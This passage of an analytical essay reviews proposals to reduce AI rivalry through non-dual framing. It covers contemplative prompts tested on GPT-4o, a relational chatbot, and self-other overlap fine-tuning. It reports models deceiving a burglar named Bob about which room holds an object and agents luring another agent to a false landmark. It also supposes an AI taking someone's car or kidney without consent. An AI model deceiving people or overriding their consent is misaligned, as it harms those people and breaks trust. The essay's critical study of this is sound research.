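Another of their formulas would work better. To make an agent's beliefs easier to revise, they raise its prior, the probability it gives a state before seeing the evidence, to a power $\alpha$. Suppose an AI puts the odds at 99 to 1 that its actions don't affect the people next door, and then observes something ten times as likely if they do. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1, and the AI is still 91% confident that it has no effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the prior odds shrink to about 10 to 1, and the observation brings them down to roughly even. But the same change would make a belief in interdependence just as easy to overturn, and it wouldn't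 change how much the AI cares about the neighbours.

Laukkonen and colleagues present the formulas as illustrations and haven't built a system that uses them. For current language models, they suggest adding clauses on interdependence to the written principles that guide training, or rewarding a model for recognising interdependence in its reasoning and penalising zero-sum thinking. In the discussion below the LessWrong post, its author suggests selecting training data that emphasise interdependence. None of them has tested these ideas. Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI to the training text, and their experiment gives some reason to think that different data could change behaviour. To isolate the effect of interdependence, researchers would need to compare two sets of stories in which the AI behaves equally well, with only one set describing it as part of a larger whole.

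### Contemplative prompts

Laukkonen and colleagues did test prompts. They gave GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts, either unchanged or together with one of six sets of contemplative instructions. The non-duality instructions included the statement that there is "no fundamental separation between 'self' and 'other'". GPT-4o also graded the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

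| Instructions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation (reflecting on one's assumptions) | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles combined | 74.7 |

The gain from the non-duality prompt was statistically significant, but it's hard to attribute to a weaker boundary between self and other. GPT-4o scored less than two points lower with the mindfulness instructions, which don't mention self and other, and that gap could easily be chance. The non-duality prompt also asked GPT-4o to consider how its response would affect everyone's well-being, which might raise the score on its own. A prompt that only asked for care and caution would have been a useful comparison.

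The grading favours the contemplative prompts too. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance make up 40% of the score. If an answer gained 30 points on each of these and stayed the same on everything else, its total would rise by 12 points, about as much as with the non-duality prompt. The pilot didn't measure general ability, so it can't show whether the prompts made GPT-4o worse at other things. It also tested responses to people's harmful requests, such as how to attack someone's reputation, rather than rivalry between an AI and people.

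### The chatbot released with *Burnout From Humans*

A group connected with Andreotti's project released a public chatbot with a relational outlook, called Aiden Cinnamon Tea. It is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with instructions written by its makers, who credit it as a co-author of the book *Burnout From Humans*. According to Decolonial Futures' *AI storm signals* (2025), the chatbot operates in a "meta-relational paradigm", which takes the entanglement of all things as a fact. In the first ten days, people downloaded the book 2,500 times and started more than 500 conversations with the chatbot.

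The makers had spent six months preparing for a hostile reaction that mostly didn't come. They sorted respondents into a few who rejected AI outright, enthusiasts who missed the point of the project, and the cautiously curious, who interested them most. This is evidence that some people want to talk to such a chatbot, but the respondents were not a representative sample, and the account includes no comparison with ordinary ChatGPT.

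The project leaves open whether Aiden gives different advice or only uses different language. It would be unfair to call it a failed experiment for that reason, because its makers said they released it to listen rather than to measure. To find out, someone could ask both chatbots the same practical questions, without mentioning relationships, and have judges who don't know which chatbot gave each answer check whether it takes into account the other people affected.

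### Training for overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues tried to change the model itself. They define self-other overlap as the similarity between a model's internal representations when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about others in similar contexts. In their starting scenario, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which of two rooms holds the object, and Bob asks it which one. An answer counts as deceptive if it sends Bob to the room with a cheap object.

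To increase the overlap, they wrote pairs of prompts that were nearly identical. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the output of the attention mechanism at one layer, and fine-tuned the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}} \rVert^2,$$

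where $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are the two sets of activations and $d$ is how many numbers each contains. If one pair of activations were (1, 3) and (2, 1), the loss would be (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. Nothing in the training labels an answer as honest. The idea is that if the model processes a suggestion to Bob as it would a suggestion to itself, it will name the room it would choose for itself.

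They tested three open models on new objects and rooms, repeating the training five times for each model. They also tested the models on two quite different scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, and on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot ability scored out of 10.

| | Mistral (7B) | Gemma 2 (27B) | CalmeRys (78B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
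| With a prompt to be honest instead | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room, before and after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| MT-Bench, before and after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The effect is large, and confusion alone can't explain it, because a model that picked rooms at random would deceive Bob half the time. The two larger models lost about 5% of their MT-Bench scores. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a drop in Mistral's deception rate from 95.2% to 15.9%, so Mistral's baseline may depend on the test setup.

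It's less clear that overlap made the models honest. In Gemma, the measured difference between self and other didn't change in one type of layer, so the team looked at another type, where it fell by about 30%. They also didn't compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trains models against deception directly, without trying to merge self and other. Another useful control would apply the same loss to pairs about two other people, such as Bob and Alice. If that made a model just as honest, the effect wouldn't be specific to the boundary between self and other.

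Even a clean result would only partly support the argument about rivalry, because the rivalry came from the prompt, which said that the model wanted the object and wanted to keep others from stealing it. If the model deceives Bob while playing that role, the cause may not be how it represents itself outside the story.

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained small networks to control two agents in a simulated space. The blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and the red agent follows it because it can't tell them apart. In the deceptive version, the blue agent earns a reward for luring the red one to the false landmark. After overlap training, it behaved more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception was still in place. They added a term to the loss to keep the agent's movements close to its earlier ones:

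$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the same measure of difference as before, and $v$ is the agent's velocity. "Self" means that the red agent is out of the blue agent's sight, and "other" means that it is nearby. The first term therefore rewards the blue agent for processing the scene in the same way whether or not the red agent is nearby. Such an agent can't lure the red agent into a trap, but it also can't wait for the red agent to catch up, so overlap is hard to distinguish from indifference in this experiment.

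*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls overlap training "primarily intuition-driven" and points out that researchers must first correctly identify the representations of self and other. It draws instead on simulation theory, which holds that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place and using their own decision-making. Simulation keeps self and other distinct, since imagining being Bob requires knowing, for example, that he hasn't seen a particular object.

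### Whether an AI without the boundary would respect other people's

A commenter on the LessWrong post asks whether non-duality is "the opposite of the solution". People who ask an AI to mine gold want it to distinguish resources it may use from those it may not. If it draws no line between itself and the world, everything might look like its own to use. According to the post, such an AI would see destroying the environment as harming itself, but the commenter replies that it wouldn't if the destruction helped it achieve its goal. A related worry about overlap training is that a robot asked for a sandwich might make one for itself instead of for the person who asked.

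Laukkonen and colleagues answer the simplest version of this objection. In their account, non-duality still allows one to distinguish one's own body and actions from other people's, but it involves understanding that such distinctions are constructed and interdependent. The post similarly compares the AI and the world to one body, which has distinct parts but wouldn't let one arm grow at the expense of everything else.

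There is some evidence that models can still make practical distinctions between self and other. Carauleanu and colleagues told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought it was. After overlap training, Mistral and Gemma were still right every time, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time. But this tests whether a model can keep track of Bob's beliefs, while the sandwich problem concerns what Bob wants. In the burglar scenario, Bob and the model want the same object, so treating Bob like itself happens to produce the honest answer. Suppose instead that the model wants a vase and Bob asks which room has the umbrella he needs. A model that puts itself in Bob's position would tell him where the umbrella is, while one that treats Bob like itself would send him to the vase.

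The reply is weaker on consent. A surgeon can remove a gangrenous toe for the good of the whole body, and only the patient has to agree. An AI could know whose kidney is whose and still take one from an unwilling person to save someone else, if it thought the whole would benefit. Laukkonen and colleagues want to remove the fixed boundary between self and other "at least in determining value or importance". Counting everyone's welfare equally is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't determine who gets to decide, which is why consent is one of the best reasons for treating people as separate.

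A better version of the proposal would drop the boundary between self and other when weighing people's interests but keep it when deciding whose permission is needed. That version is close to ordinary impartial ethics with individual rights. Researchers could test whether overlap training preserves the boundary for permission by giving a model a good use for Bob's car after Bob has refused to lend it. If the model took the car more often after training than before, the objection would hold for this method.

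### A habit or a blind spot

Carauleanu and colleagues trained all three models five times each in a total of about 65 minutes on one graphics processor, so at least one difference in how models treat themselves and others takes little computation to change. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers vary with what they identify as, such as their weights, their model family or a single running instance. Both results suggest that a model's sense of self is a habit that can be changed.

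The change may not last as models become more capable. The LessWrong commenter who recommended self-other overlap to the post's author doubts that it has yet produced lasting alignment. A model that can report Bob's beliefs separately from its own still has the information it needs to deceive him, and later fine-tuning could bring the old behaviour back. However, if separability is fixed, the large effect of an hour of training needs an explanation.

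But the models that deceived Bob already had the relevant facts about relations. To mislead him, a model has to use what he wants, what he doesn't know and how he will respond to its answer. Overlap training changed what the models did with those facts, so its success doesn't show that a blind spot about dependence would be equally easy to remove.

A prompt also helps only if someone thinks to use it, and a patient who doesn't know that scabies spreads through a household has no reason to ask for an answer that considers other people. Developers could add the instruction to every conversation, if it works. Researchers could test whether it does by asking models about an invented contagious disease with no extra instruction, with the non-duality prompt, or with a plain reminder to consider who else is affected. If the plain reminder were enough, the problem could be corrected without giving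 the models a new view of reality. If the non-duality prompt led them to write warmly about interconnection but still recommend treatment only for the patient, it would have changed only their tone. The critic's case would be much stronger if the models kept overlooking the household even after fine-tuning on similar cases.
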